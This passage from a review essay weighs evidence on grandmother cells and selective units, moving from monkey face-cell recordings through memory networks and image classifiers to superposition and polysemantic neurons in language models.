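Good reconstructions alone would not be evidence against cells dedicated to individuals, because Page's localist network also carried much information about faces that had no unit of their own. The important evidence is that the AM cells responded almost equally to faces that differed only at right angles to their axes. A cell dedicated to one face should fire less as the face changes in any direction, as Ada's cell does in the table.

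The researchers also worked out a cell's axis during the recording, generated faces that varied along it and at right angles to it, and showed them to the monkey while still recording from the same cell. Faces that looked very different produced nearly identical responses if they had the same position along the axis.

In a further test on 32 cells, they fitted two models to the responses to 1,900 faces and tested their predictions on another 100. The axis model explained 57% of the variance on average, while a model in which firing depends on the distance from one ideal face explained 42%. Responses in half of a cell's trials predicted about 71% of the variance in the other half, so both models missed some of the variance that could be predicted.

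This also explains the very selective cells. Suppose cell 1 had a threshold and fired only when the nose and eye numbers added up to at least 4. It would not fire for anyone in the table, but would fire for a woman with a huge nose and ordinary eyes and for one with an ordinary nose and huge eyes. Chang and Tsao describe AM cells like this, which respond to a few faces with no obvious resemblance. An experimenter who happened to show only one of those faces would think the cell stood for one person.

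### The monkeys didn't know these people

Bowers's main objection is that nobody has proposed grandmother cells for strangers' faces. The monkeys had never met the people in the photographs, and the 2,000 other faces were invented. In Bowers's words, the grandmother cell theory is about "how we recognize *familiar* categories", so an experiment with unfamiliar faces can't test it. Bowers and colleagues make the same complaint about most of the evidence against grandmother cells. They want neuroscientists to compare the units in models that include grandmother cells with neurons that respond to things the animal can identify.

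Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, call the idea of one neuron for one face a straw man, since researchers had long proposed that populations of cells identify faces. This is too dismissive, because Bowers and Page defend a version of the idea.

Bowers is right that the absence of a cell for a particular stranger proves nothing, but Chang and Tsao also tested how cells' responses varied from face to face. In Bowers's version, a cell for a familiar person also responds, more weakly, to people who resemble that person, and Page expects such a cell to respond in an orderly way even to faces it has never encountered. If an AM cell stood for one of the monkey's keepers, its responses to strangers should therefore have fallen with their distance from the keeper's face. The model with one ideal face could describe such a cell, because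 the ideal face didn't have to be one that the monkey saw in the experiment, but the axis model fitted the responses better.

This argument works only for familiar faces that are fairly close to the test faces. Monkeys mostly need to recognise other monkeys, whose faces are far from any human's. Suppose a cell stands for a monkey at (20, 0) in the two-number space. The average human face is 20 steps away, Beth is 20.1 and Ada is 18. The cell would respond slightly more to Ada than to the other two and barely distinguish Beth from the average face, so among human faces it would look like a cell with an axis for nose width. Chang and Tsao's model did not allow for this, because they limited the ideal face to twice the average distance of real faces from the centre. So I think the familiar-face objection is weak when the familiar faces are keepers' but much stronger when they are other monkeys'.

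### What would count against the hypothesis

If unfamiliar faces can't refute the hypothesis, its defenders should be able to name a result with familiar faces that would. Finding that a cell has an axis would not refute it, because in a space with many dimensions such a cell can easily respond more to Ada than to anyone else the viewer knows. If faces vary independently along 50 dimensions, a typical face lies about seven standard deviations from the centre. Along the direction of that face, the most extreme of 5,000 other faces would reach only about four. A cell whose axis points at Ada's face could therefore be Ada's unit by Page's definition.

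A better test would use Chang and Tsao's engineered faces with a familiar individual. The experimenter finds a cell that responds most to one monkey the animal knows, then changes that monkey's face at right angles to the cell's axis until the animal treats it as a stranger. If the cell keeps firing just as strongly, its firing alone can't identify the familiar monkey. If the firing drops whichever direction the face is changed in, the result would be good evidence for Bowers's view.

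Failing to find dedicated cells could also be evidence against them, given enough recordings. Suppose a monkey knows 200 individuals, a region's cells are divided equally among them, and an experimenter shows the monkey nine of their faces. About 4.5% of the cells should be dedicated to one of those nine individuals, so the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 cells is about 1%.

A defender of grandmother cells could still answer that the dedicated cells are in some later region. Bowers has made this argument about the monkey face cells studied by Abbott, Rolls and Tovee. Page, who is on his side, calls the argument valid but "somewhat unsatisfactory", because one could always make it. The defender therefore has to name the region before the recording, preferably one where damage is known to stop the animal recognising individuals.

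### Recordings with familiar faces

Landi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2021) came much closer to the experiment that Bowers wanted in *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole*. They recorded from 98 cells in a face patch at the front tip of the temporal lobe and 130 in AM. They showed two monkeys 205 pictures, including 145 faces. Among these were the faces of 12 monkeys and 30 people that the two animals knew personally.

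One cell in the temporal pole responded to only one of the faces, that of a familiar monkey. Another responded to several familiar monkeys. As a group, the temporal-pole cells responded more than three times as strongly to familiar monkeys as to unfamiliar ones, but they showed no such preference for familiar people. AM cells responded about equally to familiar and unfamiliar monkeys.

Several other findings suggest that the temporal-pole cells are involved in recognition. As a blurred picture of a familiar face became clearer, the cells' response jumped instead of rising gradually. They responded almost as much to the inner part of a familiar face as to the whole, but only weakly to the eyes, nose or mouth alone. People also rely mainly on the inner features to recognise someone they know.

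Landi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a population of cells, not a single neuron, represents each familiar face. The cells ranged from very selective to very broad, and a program could identify the familiar monkeys from their combined activity. The broad cells rule out the idea that every cell in the patch responds to only one individual. But the evidence doesn't settle what the most selective cells do, since a program could also identify the monkeys from a population that included cells dedicated to one individual. The cell that fired for one face in 145 could be a grandmother cell, or it could also respond to other monkeys the animal knew but didn't see in the experiment.

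She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, dispute that the temporal pole specialises in familiar faces. They recorded from three face patches (AM, one in the temporal pole and one in the perirhinal cortex) and at first found weaker responses to familiar faces in all three. They point out that the animals in the 2021 study had never met the "unfamiliar" individuals in person but had seen their pictures thousands of times. When they mixed 36 familiar monkey faces with 1,000 unfamiliar ones, the familiar faces produced stronger responses, probably because the animals weren't expecting them.

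The rarity of familiar monkeys among the pictures might also explain part of the earlier result. Landi and colleagues showed six times as many unfamiliar monkeys as familiar ones, though equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar people, and they found the large difference only for monkeys. But AM cells did not show this difference in response to the same pictures, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

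Familiarity also changed the code, which is the more important result for Bowers. In AM and the perirhinal patch, a cell's responses to familiar faces initially followed the same axis as its responses to strangers, but they stopped following it after about 105 milliseconds in AM and later in the perirhinal patch. The strongest response was then often to a familiar face in the middle of the old axis, and a program trained on the late responses to strangers was poor at reading the features of familiar faces. As Bowers had argued, experiments with strangers therefore can't show how the brain represents acquaintances.

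However, the researchers didn't find that familiar faces have their own cells. A new axis accounted for the responses to the 36 familiar faces about as well as the old axis did for an equal number of unfamiliar faces. That looks like a distributed code with different axes, but the test isn't decisive. The analysis described each face with 20 numbers, and an axis fitted to 36 points in a 20-dimensional space can nearly match the responses of a cell that simply prefers one of the faces. Engineered versions of the familiar faces would help here too.

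A single axis may not describe a face cell's responses even to unfamiliar faces. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), face cells first respond along an axis that helps to detect faces, then switch after about 100 milliseconds to more varied axes that help to tell faces apart. Chang and Tsao's reconstructions used spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds after each face appeared, so they combine the two stages. In people, the difference between the codes for familiar and unfamiliar faces is "a key open question", according to *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding of human face familiarity* (2026).

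### Two older findings

Axis coding offers a different interpretation of two results from the 1990s. Among 850 recordings, Young and Yamane found one neuron that strongly favoured one face out of 27. Sakai, Naya and Miyashita found that some cells responded less the more a pattern differed from the one a monkey had learned.

| | Young and Yamane | Sakai, Naya and Miyashita |
|---|---|---|
| What the cell favoured | One face among 27 | Both patterns of a learned pair |
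| Gradual changes to the favourite? | No | Yes |
| Could an axis cell with a threshold do this? | Easily | Only if the changes all moved down its axis |

The first result is more famous as a candidate grandmother cell, but it is weaker evidence. Suppose an axis cell has a high threshold and fires only for the 3.6% of faces furthest along its axis. If 27 faces are shown, there is a 37% chance that exactly one makes it fire. The cell would then seem to respond to a single individual, although it would respond to one face in 28 overall. Young and Yamane didn't claim to have found a grandmother cell and, according to Thomas and French, concluded that a sparse population represents faces.

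Sakai and colleagues' cells are closer to the evidence Bowers needs. An axis cell should fire more when a pattern changes in one direction and less when it changes in the opposite direction. A weaker response whichever way the pattern changes suggests that learning created a peak at the learned pattern. The face cells in the experiments with strangers lacked such a peak. But a cell can have one without being necessary for recognition.

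### Deleting data and silencing cells

Thomas and French base their causal argument partly on the tree experiment described earlier. In 2002, Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels found that the program did not become significantly less accurate when they left the experiment's 57 selective neurons out of their analysis. We should expect this result if the code is *redundant*, meaning that several groups of cells carry the same information, even if the monkey relied on the selective neurons.

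Thomas and French suggest that the selective neurons contributed little because each responded to too few of the trees. This may be a limit of the sample, since a brain has far more than 57 such neurons, and together they could respond to trees that these missed. The task also required only telling trees from non-trees, so it provides little evidence about neurons that might identify a particular tree.

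Silencing a cell is different from deleting its data because other cells may depend on it. Suppose a selective cell sends signals to a broad cell, and the broad cell fires for Ada only when it receives them. If the selective cell's data are deleted, a program can still detect Ada from the broad cell's recorded activity. Silencing the selective cell would stop the broad cell from firing for Ada, and recognition might fail. Decoding can also overstate a cell's importance, because a program can use signals that the brain ignores. Rossion and Taubert criticized the face reconstructions on similar grounds, and Bowers agrees that a program may succeed with cells that are unimportant for the function in question.

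Even the results of silencing cells may be misleading if the code is redundant. The table shows whether a monkey should still recognise a familiar companion under three hypotheses, assuming that the two groups of cells work independently.

| Cells silenced | Selective cells are idle | Either group is enough | Selective cells are necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Yes | Yes | No |
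| Broad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | No | No |

Silencing only the selective cells can't distinguish between the first two hypotheses. An experimenter also has to silence the broad cells and leave the selective ones working, which is difficult if the selective cells get their input from the broad ones. If there are 20 selective cells for the companion and any one of them is enough for recognition, silencing 19 should have no effect.

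She and colleagues silenced cells by injecting the drug muscimol into the perirhinal patch while recording in AM. Many AM responses became stronger or weaker, which shows that AM receives signals from the patch. But the axes for familiar faces still separated from those for unfamiliar ones, and a program could still tell from AM activity whether a face was familiar. The familiarity signal in AM therefore doesn't depend on the perirhinal patch. This is causal evidence about the source of a neural signal, but to learn what recognition depends on, researchers would have to silence cells while the monkey was identifying its companions.

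### Losing one person

Brain damage actually removes cells, so it avoids the problem with deleted data. Von Der Heide, Skipper and Olson (2013), in *Anterior temporal face patches*, describe patients with damage near the front of the temporal lobe who can still perceive faces but have trouble remembering whose they are. This is good evidence that recognising people depends on this part of the brain, which includes the temporal pole. It can't show each cell's role in recognition, because the damage affects many cells at once.

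Thomas and French argue from the absence of a more specific loss, as they know of no patient who stopped recognising just one familiar person. Redundancy could explain this, as it did for Konorski's scattered units, but they reply that cells with similar preferences lie together in narrow columns of cortex. They think that early Alzheimer's disease, when damage is still limited, should sometimes destroy the column for one person.

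The columns help their argument less than they suppose. If cells with similar preferences lie together, Ada's cells probably share a column with cells for people who look like her, so a patient who lost that column would stop recognising several acquaintances. Even if each person had a separate column, a patient who knew 1,000 people and lost 1% of the columns would stop recognising about ten of them. The damage would have to be very slight to remove only one person's column, and doctors might then miss the loss, because the patient might still recognise that person by voice or from the setting, and doctors don't normally test patients on everyone they know.

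The absence of such patients counts against the "bottleneck", in which recognising Ada depends on a few cells close together. But it is consistent with a distributed code, with dedicated cells that have many scattered copies, and with dedicated cells that do nothing. Thomas and French favour the "integrated" arrangement, in which the broad cells already drive the output fully. To explain why the brain would keep dedicated cells as well, they say that evolution often fails to remove what is useless and that these cells would do no harm. That is possible, but spare copies of a useful cell would also appear to make no difference until the other copies were gone.

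## Selective units in memory models and image classifiers

In an artificial network, unlike in a brain, a researcher can record how every unit responds to every word or picture, and can remove any unit to see what the network does without it. Bowers and his colleagues used these advantages to ask why a network would develop highly selective units.

### Several words at once

Their answer starts from a weakness of distributed codes. Suppose four units represent four people, with two units active for each person.

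| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clara | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Edith | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ada and Beth together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clara and Edith together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The code works well for one person at a time, but keeping Ada and Beth active together in short-term memory produces the same pattern of activity as keeping Clara and Edith active. Researchers call this ambiguity the *superposition catastrophe*. (In work on language models, "superposition" instead means storing more features than there are units.) If each person had a dedicated unit, Ada and Beth would activate only their own two units and the ambiguity would not arise.

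In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and three colleagues trained networks to remember words, to test whether they would learn this solution. The networks were *recurrent*, meaning that the 200 hidden units between input and output also sent signals to one another, so activity from earlier words persisted. A network received a list of words one by one and then had to activate the output units for all of them at once. According to Martin's *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), each word had three "letters" from a set of 30, in which some vowel pairs such as "oo" counted as one letter. The networks learned either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words.

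Bowers's group scored each hidden unit for a given word or letter by taking its weakest response to that word or letter and subtracting its strongest response to anything else. If a unit's activity is 0.8 for one word and its next-highest activity is 0.25, its score is 0.55. They counted a unit as localist if its score was above 0.5, or below −0.5 for units that switch off for one word or letter.

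With 30 words, the networks developed units for whole words. In the hardest condition, with lists of seven words and heavily overlapping inputs, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit. With 300 words there were more words than hidden units, and the networks developed units for letters instead.

| Words in each list | Localist letter units (average) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
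| 3 | 6 | 95% |
| 5 | 28 | 80% |
| 7 | 28 | 20% |

The increase from zero to 28 fits the idea that selective units appear when a network has to keep several things apart, but Martin notes that the networks with the longest lists still failed most of the time. The researchers also tested the hidden units only with single words. A unit that responds to every first word containing *n* might respond to something else when the word comes third, and so not be a unit for *n* throughout the task. In new experiments with recurrent networks, Martin found that a greater risk of ambiguous blends did not produce more highly selective units. This failure to generalise is significant, especially because the thesis comes from Bowers's own department.

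### New words

A distributed code is supposed to handle new things better, because a new word's pattern overlaps with familiar ones. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested this with a network that had to repeat lists of words in order. Again it learned either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words. For comparison, they trained the same network on single words.

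| Training | Recall of new words | Units scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, 30 known | 81% | 0 |
| Single words, 300 known | 100% | 0 |
| Lists, 30 known | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists, 300 known | Almost as good as for known words | 14 |

The small vocabulary can't be the whole reason for the failure in the third row, since the network in the first row learned the same number of words and recalled most new ones. Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on lists drawn from 30 words resolved ambiguous blends by selecting the most likely combination of words it had learned. This works for familiar words but turns a new word into a familiar one. With 300 words, there are too many combinations for this method to work. There are about two million ways to choose seven words from 30, and about 40 trillion ways to choose them from 300. The network trained on 300 words developed letter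 units instead, which also worked for new words because those contain the same letters.

The networks with lists of 300 words needed 15 million training trials, so perhaps long training or a difficult task makes units selective. To test this, the researchers made the single-word task harder by reducing the number of hidden units. With only ten hidden units, the network needed ten million trials to learn its 300 words, and still no unit scored above 0.5.

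The letter units had little effect on sparseness. A word activated 14% of the hidden units above half strength in the network with letter units, compared with 20% in the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary. Bowers and colleagues use this result against the argument that the brain can't have a localist code because too many neurons respond to one thing. The result supports them on that point, but the network is only partly localist. Page's definition requires a unit for every member of the set, and the network had no units for words and no unit with a score above 0.1 for seven of the 30 letters.

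### Removing the letter units

Thirty-three units scored above 0.1 or below −0.1. Bowers and colleagues removed each in turn and tested the network on all 1,000 words. Removing a unit that responded to one letter almost never affected words without that letter. The network failed on about a quarter of the words with the letter on average, but this share varied widely.

| Unit | Letter | Selectivity score | Failures on words with that letter |
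|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | i | 0.99 | 0% |
| 152 | i | 0.42 | 100% |
| 56 | x | 0.86 | 0% |
| 183 | f | 0.36 | 81% |

Unit 155 detects the letter *i* almost perfectly, yet the network doesn't need it. Unit 152 is much less selective, but the network can't produce a word containing *i* without it. Unit 152 may have acted as a spare for unit 155, but there was no spare unit for *x*, so the network must also have represented *x* in some other way.

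Some units switched off for one letter. Unit 92, for example, responded less to words with *v* than to any others. When the researchers removed it, the network failed on 97% of the words without a *v*. They concluded that the unit contributed to every letter except *v*, which makes it part of a distributed code rather than a unit that signals *v* by switching off.

Bowers and colleagues regard the 25% failure rate as high, because no defender of grandmother cells expects the loss of one neuron to remove a word. Martin sees it as evidence that the letter units belonged to distributed representations, since a purely local code without copies should fail completely. The table supports Martin for *x*, but for *i* it is hard to choose between the two interpretations without removing both units together.

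### Other ways to keep things apart

Networks can also avoid ambiguous blends without dedicated units. Bowers and colleagues mention models that store a list in their connections and reactivate one word at a time. They also mention the possibility that a network could alternate rapidly between two patterns instead of holding a blend of both.

Networks can also limit interference while items remain active together. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce each input after a fixed delay. They describe *composition interference*, the same ambiguity as with Ada and Beth, in which two remembered inputs add up to a pattern that resembles a third input that never occurred. In their simplest networks, the expected loss from misreading a single input is proportional to *p*, the chance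 that an input arrives at any given moment, while the loss from misleading combinations is proportional to *p*². If inputs become ten times rarer, the first loss falls to a tenth and the second to a hundredth.

The networks that Sharma and colleagues analysed most closely had only two hidden units, yet they held inputs of many different ages by spreading the corresponding patterns apart. Pressure on memory therefore need not produce one unit per item. It may produce such units more readily in Bowers's task, where a new word arrives at every step and the memory is always crowded, but the comparison is loose because Sharma and colleagues used numbers rather than words as inputs.

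Selective units can also appear in a network that never has to hold two things in memory at once. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a network that learned to name people from photographs, one at a time, with several photographs of each person. Sixteen of its 500 hidden units each responded selectively to one person. Within the set of people the network was trained on, these units are closer to grandmother cells than the letter units are, because each stands for an individual and responds to different photographs of that person. Nobody had shown why they appeared, but Bowers suggested that the cause might be learning to give many pictures the same name, or something about the pictures themselves.

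### Units that designers assign

An image classifier always has some selective units, because its designers put them there. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and its last layer has one unit for each. When a training photograph shows a tiger shark, the target is 1 for the tiger shark unit and 0 for the other 999. The output layer is therefore a localist code for the categories. In Coltheart's terms, its units are gnostic units, since each stands for a category. They would be candidates for grandmother cells only if the categories were individuals, as in a network that tells the members of a family apart.

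This design does not guarantee that a unit responds more to every image of its own category than to images of other categories. The network chooses the category whose unit is most active, so when it correctly labels a tiger shark, the tiger shark unit is more active than the other units for that image. The same unit might still respond more to a clear photograph of a hammerhead than to a murky one of a tiger shark.

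The dispute is about the hidden layers, where nobody assigns a unit to a particular object or concept. Researchers have used several scores to decide whether a hidden unit detects an object, and these scores often give conflicting results for the same unit.

*Class selectivity* compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

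selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

where *μ*₁ is the unit's mean response to its best class and *μ*₂ its mean response to all the others. It is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

*Precision* is the share of one class among the images that activate a unit above some threshold. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a common version that uses only the 60 images with the strongest responses. If more than 75% of them show the same object, the unit counts as an object detector.

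*Network Dissection* uses images in which people have marked where each object, part or colour appears. It scores the overlap between the marked area and the area where a unit is active by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in at least one. It labels the unit a detector if the score is above 0.04. If each area covers 100 pixels, they need to share only eight, because 8/192 is just over 0.04.

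The strictest test, which Bowers's group used for the memory networks, requires a unit to respond more strongly to every member of a class than to any non-member. The unit can still respond to non-members, as the reading model's "blue" unit does to BLUR.

### Two units, opposite scores

Suppose a test set has 1,000 classes of 100 images each. Unit A fires for 80% of the images in one class and 0.5% of all the others, always at about the same strength. That is 80 images in its class and about 500 of the 99,900 outside it, so when the unit fires, the image belongs to its class only 14% of the time.

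Unit B has a response of 10 to every image in its class and 8 to every other image.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Precision with the best threshold for telling the class apart | 14% | 100% |
| Passes the strict test | No | Yes |

Of the two units, class selectivity gives the higher score to the one that is worse at identifying the class. Even a unit that fires for only one of the 100 images in its class, and for nothing else, gets a perfect score of 1, because its mean activation for the other classes, *μ*₂, is zero.

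Measuring precision on only the 60 strongest responses has a similar weakness. If unit A's responses vary slightly and the 60 strongest all happen to be to images of its own class, its precision is 100%, even though most of the other 520 images that make it fire are from other classes.

*Informedness* summarizes a detector better. It is the share of members above a threshold plus the share of non-members below it, minus 1. Unit A scores 0.80 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.795, and unit B scores 1. But informedness does not depend on how many images the other classes contain, so it doesn't measure how often a response from unit A would be a false alarm.

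### The monarch butterfly units

Gale and colleagues applied these scores to 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. In the last layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a class selectivity above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9 among the 60 images that activated them most strongly. No unit in any of the three layers passed the strict test.

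One unit counts as a monarch butterfly detector by the usual standard, because 59 of the 60 images it responded to most strongly were monarchs. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and another 72 produced no response. The best unit by a graded version of the strict test also favoured monarchs, but it responded to only 8% of them more strongly than to every non-monarch image.

A third unit had the highest informedness in the network, 0.91, again for monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not monarchs. Their totals allow at most about 98%, but if the unit were used by itself to identify monarchs, nearly every image it picked out would still be something else.

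The figure depends as much on the test set as on the unit. An informedness of 0.91 means that the threshold excludes at least 90% of the other images. If half of the photographs had shown monarchs, more than 90% of those above the threshold would have been monarchs too. The same unit could therefore look like an excellent detector in a small experiment but a very poor one among 1,000 categories, which is a reason to be cautious about neurons tested with a hundred pictures.

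Gale and colleagues found the same result in two newer classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, where they examined three units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for buses. Pictures of buses produced stronger responses on average, but many other pictures produced equally strong ones. None of the three units met the 75% standard for precision.

They also tested a popular method for working out what a unit detects, in which software generates images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. Volunteers looked at panels of these images and said whether they showed a common object. For 59% of the output units, at least 80% of the volunteers saw one, but this was true for fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. When volunteers agreed about a hidden unit, the object they named often had nothing to do with the photograph that activated the unit most.

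This is strong evidence that AlexNet's hidden layers are not localist for its 1,000 categories, but weaker evidence about whether they are localist for other sets of things. A unit that responded perfectly to wheels would be a local representation of wheels, but it would fail the strict test for buses, cars and bicycles. Gale and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that one of the monarch units responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. The tests used only photographs, so they can't show whether any unit responds to both a monarch and its written name, as some concept cells do for people.

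Gale and colleagues favour the explanation that memory networks have stricter units than image classifiers because they must keep several items from blending together, whereas a classifier handles only one picture at a time. They concede that the memory networks were also far smaller, but size can't be the only factor. Martin trained small networks on handwritten digits and made the task easier by adding four pixels that identified the digit perfectly, for some or all of the ten digits. Only 12 of the 30,231 active hidden units passed the strict test. In other experiments, some classes had no unit that favoured them, but the networks could still recognise them from units that favoured something else.

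### Removing one unit from a classifier

How well a unit detects a concept does not show how important it is to the network. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's importance by setting its activity to zero and recording how much worse the network became at classifying new images. They did this in a small network for handwritten digits and in larger ones for photographs.

In the digit network, class selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network that classified ten kinds of objects, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. Their results on batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activity within the network, are consistent with this. It lowered the selectivity of units, and networks trained with it coped better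 with the loss of many units.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. They removed a unit that responded most strongly to beds and measured the effect on each kind of place separately.

| | Effect of removing the bed unit |
|---|---|
| All 365 places | From 50.6% to 50.4% correct |
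| Youth hostels | Down 23 percentage points |
| Bedrooms | Down 15 percentage points |

When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. Of the 200 test images for each place, the network correctly classified about 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms after the unit was removed. These losses are large for those two places but barely change overall accuracy across 73,000 images. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 percentage points, or about 100 of the 200 test images.

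Ranking units by how much their removal lowers overall accuracy can also put a less selective unit above a more selective one. Suppose a network classifies images into 100 equally common classes. Removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 30 percentage points, and removing another lowers accuracy on every class by one point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points in the first case and by one point in the second, so the less selective unit looks about three times as important, even though only the first removal makes any class much harder to recognise.

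Zhou and colleagues accept the result that Morcos and colleagues reported but not the conclusion that selective units are unimportant. In their own network, too, removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. When they removed the ten units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy dropped by over 40% on average, while removing ten at random made almost no difference.

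Choosing the worst-affected class out of 365 makes any unit look more important than it is, because some class will always do badly by chance. The better evidence is that the affected classes are related to the concept the unit responds to. Hostels and bedrooms contain beds, and removing the waterfall unit also harmed the classification of fountains and hot springs.

If the bed unit responds to most beds and to little else, it is a gnostic unit for beds, but the nine images that activate it most strongly can't establish whether it does, as the monarch units show. For places, it is one part of a distributed code, because the network also needs other units to tell bedrooms from hostels.

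Martin later found only a weak association between a unit's selectivity for a class and its importance for that class. Removing a unit rarely did the most damage to the class that unit was most selective for. Selectivity may thus help identify units that matter to *some* class, as in the place network, without reliably indicating which class.

### Training for and against selectivity

Removing one unit at a time can miss that unit's role if other units hold spare copies of the same information, just as silencing one group of neurons can. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, mentions an experiment in which removing single units suggested that selectivity was useless, but removing many together suggested that it helped. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, because it is done on a network that has already learned them.

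Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks to classify images correctly while keeping the class selectivity of their units low, or in other runs high. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their finding that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. They suggest that looking for it in single neurons may be a "red herring" when trying to understand how a network works.

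The experiment is good evidence that a network can classify images without class-selective units, but a network that has such units may still use them. To learn what an ordinary network relies on, researchers have to intervene on that network, as Zhou and colleagues did.

The result also concerns selectivity for whole classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which units selective for the orientation of lines were more important than other units, so a network may depend on units selective for simple features but not on units selective for objects.

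Later work found that the importance of class-selective units depends on the kind of images a network must handle and the stage of training. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Leavitt and Morcos found in a follow-up that higher class selectivity protected networks against images deliberately altered to fool them, while lower selectivity protected them against naturally occurring distortions. The 2023 paper also reports that class-selective units matter for learning in the first rounds of training. A network could therefore need these units to reach a good solution but not afterwards, in which case removing them only at the end of training would wrongly suggest that they had never mattered.

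## Neurons and learned features in language models

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. To do this well, it has to distinguish names, phrases and topics that usually far outnumber the units in a layer. Many of its units are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

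### Three features in two units

One possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction. When the feature is present, it adds a fixed pattern to the units' activity, and a stronger feature adds more of it.

Suppose two linear units have to represent three features. Each unit passes on a weighted sum of its inputs unchanged, so its activity can be negative.

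| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1's negative values help to identify B and C, but someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it most strongly would call it a detector for A. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). Unit 2 is then at 0.87, as it is for B alone, so only unit 1 shows that A is also present.

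A further layer of three units can recover the features by dot-product decoding. Each unit uses the two numbers for one feature as its weights and outputs zero if the result is negative. If B is present, the unit for A gets 1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5 and outputs 0. The unit for B gets 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1.

| Present | Units 1 and 2 | Readout A | Readout B | Readout C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
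| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout layer is localist for A, B and C, and its units are the kind of receiving neuron that Page counts as localist. The first layer can't be, because it has only two units for three features. Yet ablating unit 1 would also suggest that it represents A, because the readout for A would fall from 1 to 0, while those for B and C would fall only to 0.76.

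The last two rows of the table show the cost of superposition. Two features together come out at half strength, and all three cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features *x* and recover it as

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

where the columns of *W* are the features' directions, *b* is a set of constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two units and features that were often present, a network kept the two most important features and ignored the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more of them and tolerated the interference.

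How selective a unit looks also depends on the axes. If we turn all three directions by 30 degrees, A becomes (0.87, 0.5), B becomes (−0.87, 0.5) and C becomes (0, −1). A readout layer with the new weights works as well as before, but unit 2 now responds equally to A and B. Elhage and colleagues point out that single units are special directions only if something in the network makes them so, such as a threshold applied to each unit separately. Otherwise, a unit may look selective only because of where the axes lie.

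### One neuron, three interpretations

In the original code, unit 2 responds most strongly to B. If the inputs never included B, unit 2 would respond most strongly to A, and an experimenter would label it differently. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar problem with BERT, a language model from 2018.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" describes giving BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections and looking at the ten in each that produced the highest value for a given neuron in the last layer. Neuron 221 seemed to detect something different in each collection.

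| Collection | Sentences with the highest values |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for answering questions | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Two people judged whether sets of ten sentences had anything in common. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets chosen by a neuron's activation, but in only 14% of the sets chosen at random. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

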